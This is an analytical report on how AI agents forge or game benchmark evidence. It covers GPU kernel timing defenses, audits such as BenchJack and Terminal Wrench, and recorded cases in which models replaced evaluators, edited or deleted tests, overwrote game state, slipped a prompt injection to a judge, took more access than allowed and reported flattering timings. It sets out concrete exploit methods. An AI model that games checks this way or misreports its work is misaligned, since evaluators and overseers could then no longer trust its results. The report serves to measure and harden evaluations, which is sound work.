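A false speedup does more damage when it serves as a training reward, as it did in *CUDA-L1*. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a model to write kernels over many steps, with several protections. File permissions stop the agent from editing the correctness and timing scripts. The timer synchronizes the GPU, does warm-up runs and averages repeated measurements. Each kernel must give correct results on five random inputs. The system also blocks calls to PyTorch's built-in versions of the operations and gives the agent no web search.

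Dai and colleagues also capped the reward for large speedups. A kernel receives −1 if it is wrong, 1 if it is correct, 2 if it is also more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and 3 if it also beats PyTorch's automatic optimizer by more than 5%. They chose this scale because raw speedups had outliers and favoured easy tasks. It also means that a false 300-fold speedup earns no more than a real 6% improvement over both baselines. But an agent that can reduce the measured time by a few per cent can still gain a full point.

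The trained model produced kernels faster than the automatic optimizer's on 96.8% of KernelBench tasks, with an average speedup of 2.11. That speedup is much more believable than 50 or 120. But file permissions protect only the scripts on disk, so they would not have stopped o3's submission to METR, which changed a function in memory. Correct synchronization code likewise protects a measurement only if the submission cannot replace the function that the code calls.

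### Moving the clock to another process

One defense is to run the timer where the submitted kernel can't access it. Zeng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on 53 KernelBench tasks. They moved the verifier to a separate container and measured GPU activity with a profiler running in a different process from the submitted kernel. They then had a weaker model repeatedly attack and repair the verifier.

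To measure the effect, they told three stronger models to cheat and gave them three attempts per task. An attempt counted as a success only if the verifier reported a speedup of at least 10x and a judge model confirmed that the agent had exploited the evaluation. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Attacker | Saw the verifier's code? | Original | Separate container and external timing | After repeated repairs |
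|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | No | 85.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | Yes | 95.6% | 96.9% | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | No | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Yes | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | No | 50.9% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Yes | 64.2% | 74.2% | 44.0% |

The first change was almost enough to stop attackers who had to guess how the verifier worked, but it made little difference against those who could read its code, and Gemini's success rate with access even went up. The success rates in the rows without access are therefore low in large part because the attackers didn't know how the verifier worked. If a benchmark publishes its verifier, success rates should be closer to those in the rows with access.

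The repeated repairs helped against informed attackers, but attacks by GPT-5.6-Sol still succeeded at least once in three attempts on 90.6% of the tasks. The repairs did not make honest work much harder, since the same model produced a correct kernel with at least 95% of the reference's speed in 96.9% of attempts.

Zeng and colleagues introduced the separate container and the external timing together, so the zeros don't show how much each contributed. The zeros also don't rule out smaller forgeries, because an attack needed a reported tenfold speedup to count as a success, and a forged threefold speedup counted as a failure. On a benchmark where honest kernels gain 50%, a false threefold speedup would be a serious error.

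One task shows why an external clock was not enough. The agent had to speed up the calculation of averages over a large array. Early attacks tampered with the reference's outputs and code, and the repairs protected both. The attacking model then submitted a kernel that gave correct results during the correctness check but skipped the calculation and returned zeros during the timed runs. After the verifier began checking the output of every timed run, the next kernel calculated the average once and returned a stored copy, adding a few tiny GPU operations to make it appear that the calculation was still running. The verifier then had to supply a new input for each run, which required a lot of memory, about 8 gigabytes per input.

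The attacking model found no other way to get past the check within its budget, but Claude Opus 5 found one in a separate test. Its submission calculated the averages on the main processor and gave the GPU only trivial jobs. The submission didn't tamper with the clock, and the profiler measured GPU activity accurately, but that measurement no longer included the time spent calculating the averages.

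### Why speed targets are still hard to grade

Houlamy and colleagues left four Terminal-Bench tasks out of SplitBench, their own grading system, because the tasks set a speed target. SplitBench assumes that submitted code may control everything in the environment where it runs, so it keeps the expected answers outside. This works for most tasks because a trusted program can compare the output with the right answer, however the output was produced. A duration has no such answer, because the right value of e\*(d) depends on what happens while the code runs, and the code could falsify any time reported from inside that environment.

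A clock outside the environment could record when the verifier sends an input and when the answer comes back. This total would include work on another stream or on the main processor, and if the input is new and unpredictable, the submission can't have calculated the answer in advance. However, the total would also include the time taken to start the program and transfer the data. At 50 gigabytes per second, for example, sending an 8-gigabyte input takes about 160 ms. Improving a kernel from 6 ms to 5 ms would then shorten the total by less than 1%, which ordinary variation could easily hide.

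*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts each kernel into a real AI application and times the whole application from a separate process. The measured interval includes work on any stream or in any process, and later calculations use the kernel's outputs thousands of times, so stale or missing results soon spoil the application's accuracy. This method still loses some precision, because if a kernel accounts for a tenth of the running time, making it twice as fast saves only 5% overall.

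If the task is to cut a job from ten minutes to ten seconds, the verifier can check the speedup with an outside clock, despite a second or two of overhead. A 5% improvement in a kernel that runs for a few milliseconds is much harder to verify, because it requires a precise measurement taken close to code that the verifier cannot trust.

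## How many benchmarks can be passed by forging the evidence?

To find out how common this weakness is, several research teams have tried to pass whole benchmarks without doing the tasks. The broadest audit covered ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine. On six of the ten, the main weakness was evidence that the agent could write. Audits of individual tasks give lower figures, and much of what they found was weak tests rather than forged evidence.

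Earlier audits relied on people reading code. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang describes one that examined SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. SWE-Lancer did not store its test files securely, so an agent could overwrite them and pass every test. The audit also found that OSWorld's grader, which relied partly on outdated websites, marked some correct work as wrong and lowered agents' scores by 28 percentage points.

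In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published a blog post about an agent that attacked eight benchmarks automatically. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported that, without solving a single task, the agent scored about 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA (a set of questions for general-purpose assistants), and 73% on OSWorld. In May, the same team, Wang and colleagues, described BenchJack, a more general auditing system.

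### How BenchJack audits a benchmark

BenchJack directs a coding agent through three stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The agent reads the benchmark's code, finds the programs that run and score the tasks, and marks each point where something produced by the model under test enters the grader.
2. **Flaw scan.** It looks for eight kinds of flaw and records where each one is, how severe it is and which tasks it affects.
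3. **Exploit construction.** It writes a program that takes the place of the model under test and tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. It then runs the program and improves it.

The attack must start the benchmark in the official way, without changing anything beforehand. It may use only the information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation. But BenchJack reads all the benchmark's code while designing the attack, so its results apply to an attacker who knows exactly how the grading works.

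Two of the eight kinds of flaw matter most for forged evidence. In an isolation failure (V1), the agent and the grader share an environment, or even a process, so the agent's changes can affect the grading. In trusting untrusted output (V7), the grader accepts a signal that the agent can influence, such as a test log or a reward file, without verifying it. FrontierSWE had both flaws because the agent shared a sandbox with the grader and could forge the reward file.

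The other classes are reference answers shipped with the test (V2), graders that execute the agent's text as code (V3), agent answers that contain instructions to a language-model judge (V4), weak string matching (V5), gaps in the scoring logic (V6) and unnecessary permissions (V8). The boundaries between classes are not sharp, and Wang and colleagues use the `conftest.py` attack on SWE-bench to illustrate V1 but give V7 as the main flaw of SWE-bench Verified.

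BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in the ten benchmarks. This total is a poor measure of how easy the benchmarks are to cheat, because it includes flaws that nobody has exploited. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task can be enough to pass the whole benchmark. Isolation failures were fairly few, but they tended to affect every task.

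### Which benchmarks fell, and to what

The table shows how many tasks BenchJack's first exploit passed, and how many a new exploit passed after one round of repairs.

| Benchmark | Main flaw | First exploit | New exploit after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | V7 | 500 of 500 | 400 |
| SWE-bench Pro | V1, V7 | 731 of 731 | 171 |
| FrontierSWE | V1, V7 | 17 of 17 | 17 |
| Terminal-Bench | V1 | 241 of 241 | 228 |
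| SkillsBench | V1 | 79 of 88 | 79 |
| OSWorld | V7 | 369 of 369 | 29 |
| NetArena | V3 | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 |
| AgentBench | V3 | 300 of 903 | 135 |
| MLE-bench | V2, V6 | 74 of 75 | 74 |
| WebArena | V2, V5 | 812 of 812 | 52 |

(Wang and colleagues give Terminal-Bench's size as 89 tasks in their overview, but report the exploit results for 241.)

The first six benchmarks could be passed because the agent could write the evidence their graders read. NetArena, which tests network management, and AgentBench, a mixed collection, were vulnerable because their graders executed part of the agent's answer as code. This let the attack replace the answer-checking function with one that always reported success. It is still forgery, since the grader recorded a match it had never checked. On AgentBench the attack worked only on the database tasks, which explains the low total.

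The attacks on the remaining two benchmarks relied mainly on leaked answers. MLE-bench had made its hidden test sets by splitting public competition data with a fixed random seed, so the attack could repeat the split and recover the labels. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, let the agent's browser open a local file that contained the answers.

The WebArena result is somewhat inflated. A language model judges some WebArena tasks, and the program that stood in for the tested model also answered requests meant for the judge and declared the answers correct, which an ordinary agent could not do.

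### Why some repairs held

A second coding agent repaired each benchmark after seeing the exploit. The original exploits then passed almost no tasks, but when BenchJack audited the repaired versions, it found new exploits that got past most of the repairs. Only four benchmarks had fewer than half as many hackable tasks as before.

SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained exploitable because the agent could still supply code or programs that ran during grading. SkillsBench had the same weakness. Its repair deleted suspicious replacement tools only below a certain file size, since larger files might be genuine, so the next attack padded its files with comments to exceed the limit. On NetArena, the repair restored the grader's own functions after running the agent's code, so the next attack altered a function in a library that the grader used.

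The repair of SWE-bench Pro changed more of the design by moving the log parser out of the container, making the workspace read-only and cutting off the network. The new exploit still worked on Python projects because the clean-up removed `conftest.py` from the top folder but not from its subfolders. It could not pass any of the 465 tasks from projects in other languages.

On OSWorld and WebArena, the attacks that still worked after the first repair no longer forged evidence. Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to declare failure. The repaired grader accepted this only after several other actions, so the new exploit waited before declaring failure. On WebArena, the exploit answered every question with all the whole numbers from 0 to 999, followed by words such as "yes" and "no". The grader checked whether the text contained the right answer, which it did on 52 tasks.

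Wang and colleagues then ran three rounds of attack and repair on SWE-bench Pro, OSWorld, WebArena and AgentBench. The share of hackable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. Zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit. The researchers had chosen the four benchmarks on which the first repair worked best, so the result doesn't show that more rounds would fix the other benchmarks.

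They think the best predictor of whether a repair held was whether the grader's data came from a different user account, process or container than the agent's. This fits the benchmarks with forged evidence well. If the agent's code runs beside the grader, each repair blocks one way to forge evidence but leaves the access that made it possible.

Writable evidence explains less about exploits that use leaked answers. The repaired MLE-bench kept its hidden labels outside the agent's container, yet an exploit still passed 74 of 75 competitions by matching public test rows with the original public data. It failed the remaining competition because the repair had changed the condition for a gold medal from reaching the threshold to exceeding it. A perfect score only equalled the threshold, so an honest perfect solution would also have missed gold.

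### Counting hackable tasks

Cheating can also be easy on only some of a benchmark's tasks. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for such tasks in five collections of command-line tasks, including Terminal-Bench and SETA. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to find ways to pass without solving the task as intended. The models received the task instructions and the working environment, but not the verifier's code.

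More than 40,000 attempts on 1,860 tasks produced 395 candidates. Bercovich and colleagues confirmed 331 tasks as hackable after further attempts, classification by a judge model and some manual checks.

Overlapping teams later published two other totals from this audit. The first appeared in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), and the second came from Zeng and colleagues.

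| Published by | Tasks audited | Hackable | Share | Hackable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April | 1,860 | 331 | 18% | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June | 1,968 | 323 | 16% | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October | 1,860 | 409 | 22% | 47 of 89 |

All three papers report 3,632 successful attacks, so the totals probably differ because the researchers counted tasks differently. The figure of 1,968 includes 108 duplicates, since some tasks belong to more than one collection. Duplicates don't explain why the number of hackable tasks rose to 409, however. That rise came entirely from the Terminal-Bench family, which went from 85 hackable tasks in June to 171 in October, while SETA stayed at 238. The overall share of about a fifth is therefore fairly well supported, but the 53% for Terminal-Bench 2.0 is much less certain.

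The individual attacks seem to be real. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks where the judge had identified a successful attack and found no false positives.

However, most of the attacks did not forge evidence. Bercovich and colleagues gave each attack one or more labels. The most common label, given to 2,243 attacks, was for solutions that passed the tests but contained no real logic, which usually suggests that the tests were weak. In 529 attacks, the model read the verifier's code or the answers, which some models found even though nobody had given them access.

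The clearest forgeries replaced system programs (428 attacks), changed shared files or other state (322), or manipulated timers, counters or scores (236). Together these make up at most 27% of all attacks, because an attack can have more than one label. Another 1,071 attacks fabricated the expected output, which counts as forging evidence only if that output was a claim about the deliverable rather than the deliverable itself.

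An audit can find weak tests without telling any model to cheat. *Veritas* (2026) describes one that removed a single block of changes from the reference solution of each DeepSWE task and submitted the rest. The official verifier gave the incomplete patch full marks on 36 of 106 tasks.

### Attacks tailored to each task

Houlamy and colleagues tested the original graders of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE while converting 180 tasks to SplitBench. A model rewrote the grading for each task and wrote attacks suited to that task, such as a file that changed the reported test results. The researchers ran these attacks against the old and new graders. The original graders accepted 230 of the 429 attacks (54%), and the SplitBench graders accepted none.

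The zero is not very informative by itself, because the researchers only admitted a conversion to the study if it rejected all of its attacks. The 230 is more informative, but it is a share of attacks, and several attacks could belong to the same task. Not all of the 230 falsified a test report. One deleted a vulnerable file that the task had asked the agent to fix.

A smaller experiment gives a better idea of how much forgery contributed. Houlamy and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to attack the original tasks, and 71 of the 96 completed attempts passed without solving them. When the researchers regraded the same files with SplitBench, it rejected 55 of the 71. Most of those 55 relied on planted files, altered test settings or control of the test program. The other 16 passed both graders because of weak tests or public answers. The model's safeguards intervened in another 264 attempts, so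 these proportions may not hold for a full set of attacks.

### What the percentages measure

These audits counted different things, so their percentages cannot be ranked against each other.

| Audit | What it counted | What the attacker knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Tasks passed by an exploit built for the whole benchmark | All the benchmark's code | About 90% or more on nine of ten benchmarks |
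| Zeng and colleagues | Tasks that at least one attack passed | The instructions and the environment | 22% |
| Houlamy and colleagues | Tailored attacks that the original grader accepted | The whole task, including its tests | 54% |
| *Veritas* | DeepSWE tasks that accepted an incomplete solution | No attacker was involved | 34% |

The attacker's knowledge makes a large difference, as it did on KernelBench. In a later experiment by Zeng and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had three attempts at each of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with their original graders. It cheated successfully on 37% of the tasks when it could not see the grader's code, and on 95% when it could. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, reached 87% without seeing the code. A count of hackable tasks is therefore best treated as a rough minimum, and it is likely to rise as models improve.

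Zhong and colleagues describe an attack on KernelBench that slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up the submission. It made the reference do useless work before each timed call, and the reported speedup was 93,862 times. No model found this method in 49 attempts without access to the verifier's code.

None of the audits measured how often agents cheat in ordinary evaluations. A leaderboard can be accurate even if every task on it is forgeable, as long as the listed agents did the work. Showing that a particular score is false requires examining the runs behind it. Someone did this for the model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to Wang and colleagues, the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the project's history, which is using leaked answers rather than forging evidence.

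Examining the runs can also miss cheating. Bercovich and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how suspicious each successful attack looked, and compared the ratings with those of 2,352 legitimate runs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the legitimate runs, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the attacks when it could read the attacker's full reasoning, 62% after the researchers removed explicit mentions of cheating, and 44% when it saw only the commands and their results. The 82% rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because these models had been told to cheat and had no reason to hide it.

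### What maintainers have changed

Zhong and colleagues describe the usual response as manual and reactive, with maintainers removing the submission and patching that verifier after someone discovers an exploit. OpenAI went further earlier in 2026 and stopped using SWE-bench Verified after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited, Buntz reported. That decision was about the quality of the tests, and would have been justified even if nobody could forge their results.

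Terminal-Bench has changed the most. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes version 2.1, in which the maintainers revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review. To audit tasks, they also adopted an early version of the attack-and-repair method by Zhong, Zeng and their colleagues. In September 2026, contributors published a review of how agents could cheat during verification. Harbor responded in October with a tool that runs submitted code under a restricted user account.

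Houlamy and colleagues report that four versions of Terminal-Bench had been released since 2.0 by November, and that the latest had begun to use the stronger grader. The audit figures for version 2.0 therefore don't describe the current benchmark. SWE-bench's grading has changed less, and the version of its harness that they examined still relied on the test log.

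## What have frontier models been recorded doing to scoring code and results?

Audits show how an agent could cheat, but since 2025 evaluators and AI developers have also published many records of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, actually trying to. Agents have edited tests, replaced an evaluation function, overwritten the position in a chess game and moved work out of a timed interval, in many cases without being asked to cheat. Many of these attempts failed, and several of the best-known cases from 2026 involve leaked answers rather than forged evidence.

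Tampering tells us more about ordinary use when the agent does it unprompted during a normal task. If researchers told the agent to cheat, the result shows only that it can. Some studies fall in between because the researchers don't mention cheating but set a task that is almost impossible to do honestly.

### Early records from 2025

In a chess study, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a command line and asked them to win against a much stronger chess engine. The models could write to the file that stored the board position, which was the evidence of how the game had gone, and some overwrote it with a position in which they were winning. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes did this without any hint, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

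METR's June 2025 study, which included o3's kernel with the disabled wait, is better evidence of unprompted behaviour because METR was measuring what models could do and had not asked them to cheat. It used HCAST, a large collection of software tasks, and RE-Bench, a small set of research-engineering tasks. To find reward hacking, METR looked for abnormally high scores and used classifiers and a language-model judge. It probably missed some cases, because an impossible score is easier to detect than a modest, believable one.

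In one run, o3 replaced the evaluator with a function that always reported success. It also created an object that counted as equal to anything. Both were forged evidence in the strict sense.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, but in every run on one RE-Bench task. In that task, the agent must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model while keeping the resulting weights almost the same as those from the original script. The scoring program times the script and adds up the differences between the two sets of weights, which must total less than 5.3.

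The easy way to pass is to copy the reference weights and skip the training. The measured time and the match between the weights are then both genuine. Such a run exploits a leaked answer and a weak test, so the 100% figure does not measure how often o3 tampered with evaluators.

METR suggested that visible scoring code might explain the gap between RE-Bench and HCAST, since agents could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench but usually not on HCAST. This fits the later results of Zeng and colleagues, whose attackers did much better when they could read the verifier. But agents on RE-Bench are also asked to get the best score they can, while a fixed pass mark gives an agent a reason to stop. Showing that visibility was the cause would require running the same tasks with the scoring code hidden.

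### What happened when METR asked o3 not to cheat

o3 might simply have misunderstood what METR wanted. METR checked this by asking it whether its plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10.

METR also changed the instructions. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

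| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| An instruction to keep to the approach the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A claim that the script will help Alzheimer's researchers, with a request to avoid shortcuts | 70% |

No wording came close to stopping the cheating, and the differences between wordings could be chance. All the figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 runs per wording, too few to show that asking for the intended method makes cheating worse.

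A software engineer later repeated the fine-tuning task with o3 as a one-week project, using 10 runs for each prompt. A language-model judge classified all 10 runs with the original prompt as reward hacking. Telling o3 that it couldn't just copy the reference model made no difference, and neither did longer, clearer instructions. Warning it that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification reduced the number to 3 out of 10. When the engineer rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague, o3 went back to cheating.

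A fall from 10 to 3 is unlikely to be chance alone, but this was one model on one task, in an adapted version of the benchmark, and the engineer had tried several other wordings first. The judge was also the only method used to detect reward hacking, and the engineer had checked it on only a few examples. The effect of the warning is worth testing properly, but this result does not show that warnings work.

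### Edited tests that the grader ignored

Late in 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. Because there were too many logs for people to read, CAISI gave language-model reviewers a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples and a category for anything else. People then checked each case of successful cheating before CAISI reported it.

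All five models compared on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks (GPT-5, o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528) edited test code on at least one task. o4-mini did so most often, with eight instances. The models changed expected outputs, suppressed warnings or skipped failing tests. These edits did not affect scores because the harness restores the test files before grading.

An edited test is not always an attempt to cheat. Some agents in Houlamy and colleagues' ordinary runs also changed tests, and a programmer may have a good reason to update an expected output. Skipping a test because it fails is harder to justify.

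o3 also tried to make the tests import a newer version of the library it was supposed to be fixing, which would already contain the fix. One way to do this is to add a file called `sitecustomize.py`, which Python loads automatically when it starts. This is close to the `conftest.py` attack that Wang and colleagues built deliberately, but here nobody had asked for it. It never worked in CAISI's logs.

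Most of the successful cases on SWE-bench Verified were not forgeries. o4-mini passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests but would clearly fail as a real repair. In one, an assertion (a line that stops a program if a condition is false) was failing because a table had overlapping keys and values. o4-mini disabled the assertion and left the overlap in place, and the tests were too weak to catch this.

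CAISI found a similar weakness in CVE-Bench, where an agent must attack a server through a known security flaw. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that would trap the server in an infinite loop, but the grader checked only whether the server still responded. GPT-4o instead sent a continuous stream of random data until the server stopped responding.

Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common. On CVE-Bench, for example, several models edited a local copy of the server's source code to remove its protections, although the server they had to attack was running elsewhere. CAISI presumes they were trying to weaken the real server.

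These counts aren't a ranking of the models, because CAISI tested the models on different benchmarks and different numbers of times. CAISI also acknowledges that its reviewers may have missed cases.

### Timings, tests and judges in Anthropic's records

AI companies publish system cards describing the abilities and risks of many new models. Anthropic reported several relevant cases in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview.

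In one evaluation, Mythos Preview had to speed up the training of a language model. It moved all the relevant computation into a function that ran outside the timed call, so the timed call only had to look up the result. This method resembles the GPU submissions that worked on a second stream. In a forecasting task, the same model found the test data used for grading and trained on those leaked answers. Anthropic had not seen either trick before in these evaluations. It excluded runs in which its checks had found a problem, and people reviewed all the highest-scoring runs.

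In another case, which involved no tampering, a user asked Mythos Preview to make a program faster. After finishing the optimization, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, hoping for a lucky measurement. It noted that the stable median was about 7.58 microseconds, but recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST".

Each of those measurements was genuine, but the lowest of many noisy timings makes a program look faster than it usually is. Here the apparent gain was only 1.4%. Anthropic gave this as an example of the model falling short of its human researchers, not of cheating. A verifier that accepted the agent's best reported time instead of making its own measurements would be open to the same error, even if the agent could not touch the clock or the scoring code.

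Anthropic also used automated tools to review several hundred thousand records from the model's training. In some, the model had deleted failing tests instead of fixing the fault, as earlier models had done, but Anthropic gives no rate for this. In about 0.2% of training episodes, the tools flagged the model for gaining more access than the task allowed, for example to recover information deliberately hidden from it.

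While Anthropic's staff were using an earlier version of the model, it added text intended to make a language-model judge accept its code. The judge had rejected the code several times, partly for good reasons and partly because of a fault in the surrounding software. In its reasoning, the model called this a prompt injection, the usual name for instructions hidden in material that another model will read. Anthropic saw fewer than 10 such cases and thought this attempt would fool very few models.

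### When cheating makes a score unusable

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI had to approve the report under the terms of the evaluation, though METR says the company's review did not change the report's conclusions.

In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Both are mainly cases of leaked answers, but the first worked because submitted code can reach the grading process, which also makes many forgeries possible.

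METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. The result depended on how METR counted the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
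| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Even if it had detected every case, nobody knows whether the model would have solved those tasks honestly, so counting the runs as either failures or successes may misrepresent its ability. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

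Other well-known cases from 2026 also involved searching for answers. Rogero cites an earlier METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its runs on early tasks from MirrorCode, a benchmark that requires the agent to recreate a program without seeing its source code. The model tried several elaborate ways to steal the grading material from the testing software, and making the score unwritable would not have prevented this.

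METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which drew on METR's own tests, company reports and published incidents, concluded that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. In the recorded cases, agents cheated on the tasks they had been given, and METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

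### Where agents cheat, and how far into a run

The attack routes described earlier come from runs that Zheng and colleagues collected. They started from more than 31,000 public runs on SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench 3 and ClawsBench, whose tasks use mock online services. They kept runs with complete records, and three annotators independently reviewed each one. The final collection, published in September 2026, has 456 runs, 314 of which contain reward hacking.

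The 69% share does not measure how often agents cheat, because Zheng and colleagues selected the runs for study and the collection includes attacks that people had asked for. Dividing 314 by 31,000 would not give a rate either, because the annotators did not review the remaining runs. Most of the runs with reward hacking (252) also came from one source, the checks that Terminal-Bench 3's maintainers ran on their tasks.

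For each episode in the collection, the researchers looked for the first condition that had made the cheating possible. Where they could classify it, the most common was writable authoritative state, meaning something that the agent could change and that the grading then treated as true. Exposed answers and weak final checks were the next most common.

They could not classify 43% of the conditions. In about half of these, the agent had relied on some feature of its workspace that the verifier never used, much like the models that edited the wrong copy of the server code in CVE-Bench. In about another fifth of them, the verifier loaded the agent's deliverable in a way that let it run code during grading.

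Agents usually did some legitimate work before trying to cheat. The median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Inspecting the container at the start would reveal the weakness but not the cheating, and checking the final answer might not reveal how the agent had produced it.

In two runs from Terminal-Bench 3, the forged evidence came from the deliverable itself. In the first, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The agent's file turned on a debugging option that skips the kernel, the part of Lean that does the final checking, and then supplied an invalid proof. An isolated verifier rebuilt the project from scratch, but it used the agent's file, so it also skipped the kernel and gave full marks.

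In the other run, the agent had to write a program that decides whether two mathematical answers are equivalent. It also had to run a small language model on a set of problems and report its accuracy. The program it submitted contained memorized answers to the visible examples. The program also searched the call stack for the verdict the caller expected, as o3 had done in METR's kernel task. The agent then built the results file from the correct answers without running the model.

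The editing history can show that such tampering was deliberate. The agent that made a simulated robot nearly weightless later revised its code so that the tampering function could find the robot's file during grading. But the collection includes both requested and unprompted cheating, so these examples alone do not show that agents tamper without being asked.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how well a language model could identify cheating from only the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome. It was right in 36% of cases, while their own system, which also used infrastructure records, was right in 96% of the cases where it gave a verdict. They had chosen tasks that were hard to judge without such records, so the result doesn't mean that CAISI's reviewers were usually wrong, but it is a good reason to treat counts based only on transcripts with caution.

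### Misunderstanding, puzzle-solving or habit?

Misread instructions probably explain some of these cases. GPT-4o made the server unresponsive, which was the effect the grader was checking for. METR says the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how much cheating it observes.

Misunderstanding does not explain o3's behavior well, because o3 said that its plan went against the user's intention and kept copying weights after being explicitly told not to. The question may have prompted that answer, since asking a model about its plan suggests that something is wrong with it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during unwanted actions and regularly found patterns that it associates with breaking rules or concealment, even when the model's written reasoning gave no clear sign of them. Interpreting such patterns is uncertain, and Anthropic looked at selected examples.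 Even so, misunderstanding seems unlikely to be the main explanation.

Another possibility is that models treat the set-up as a puzzle in which beating the grader is legitimate. In the small replication, o3 mentioned a "scoreboard" and an "autograder environment" in its visible reasoning. A competition-style threat of disqualification also worked where a plain prohibition had failed. Rogero cites a benchmark by Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification. This suggested to Thaman that models often see exploits as ordinary problem-solving.

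But agents also disable tests in real coding sessions, where there is no scoreboard. Rogero describes a study by the research organisation Transluce that found flagrant or highly consequential cases of misreporting success or weakening review in nearly 2% of the sessions it examined. This is evidence against the puzzle explanation but doesn't rule it out, because models sometimes mistake real work for a test.

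The remaining explanation is that models learn the habit in training, where a trick that raises the score becomes more likely to recur. Rogero quotes the reasoning of an OpenAI model during training: "We can circumvent verify to always return true." o3 did essentially the same thing to METR's evaluator. Rogero also describes an experiment in which OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research tested what o3 did when a user's instructions conflicted with what the grader would reward. As training continued, o3 increasingly favoured the grader.

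Habit would explain why polite requests had so little effect. It could also explain why models edit tests that the harness will restore, since an action that was rewarded in some training environments might persist where it is useless. The useless attempts in CAISI's logs are therefore easier to explain as habit than as clever puzzle-solving. The link to training is still an inference, because public records of a model's behaviour rarely include its training history. The two explanations also overlap, since a model trained on many scored exercises could learn to treat other tasks as exercises too.

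## How often do models tamper with evidence, and what changes the rate?

Published rates of cheating range from zero to 100%, and they can differ widely for the same model. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau et al., 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 97% of its runs, while *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) reported a rate of 8.5% for the same model. The two studies counted different things as cheating, and neither figure has much to do with evidence the agent could write. Two other studies are more relevant. One found tampering in half of all runs by two small, old models, and the other in roughly 1% of runs by a mixed group of stronger models.

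### When the evaluator is one of the agent's files

Besides their scripted attacks, Atinafu and Cohen ran two models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion), on the same three machine-learning tasks with an ordinary instruction to improve the metric. Two agent programs drove each model, for a total of 240 runs per model under each set of rules. They counted a patch as attempted tampering if it changed `evaluate.py` or otherwise changed how the metric was computed or reported. They counted reading the held-out data during training as attempted leakage.

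The agents attempted tampering in 50% of runs and never attempted leakage. The tampering attempts succeeded when the evaluator was editable but, like the scripted attacks, all failed when clean external code did the scoring. Locking the evaluator made the median run 25–31% longer.

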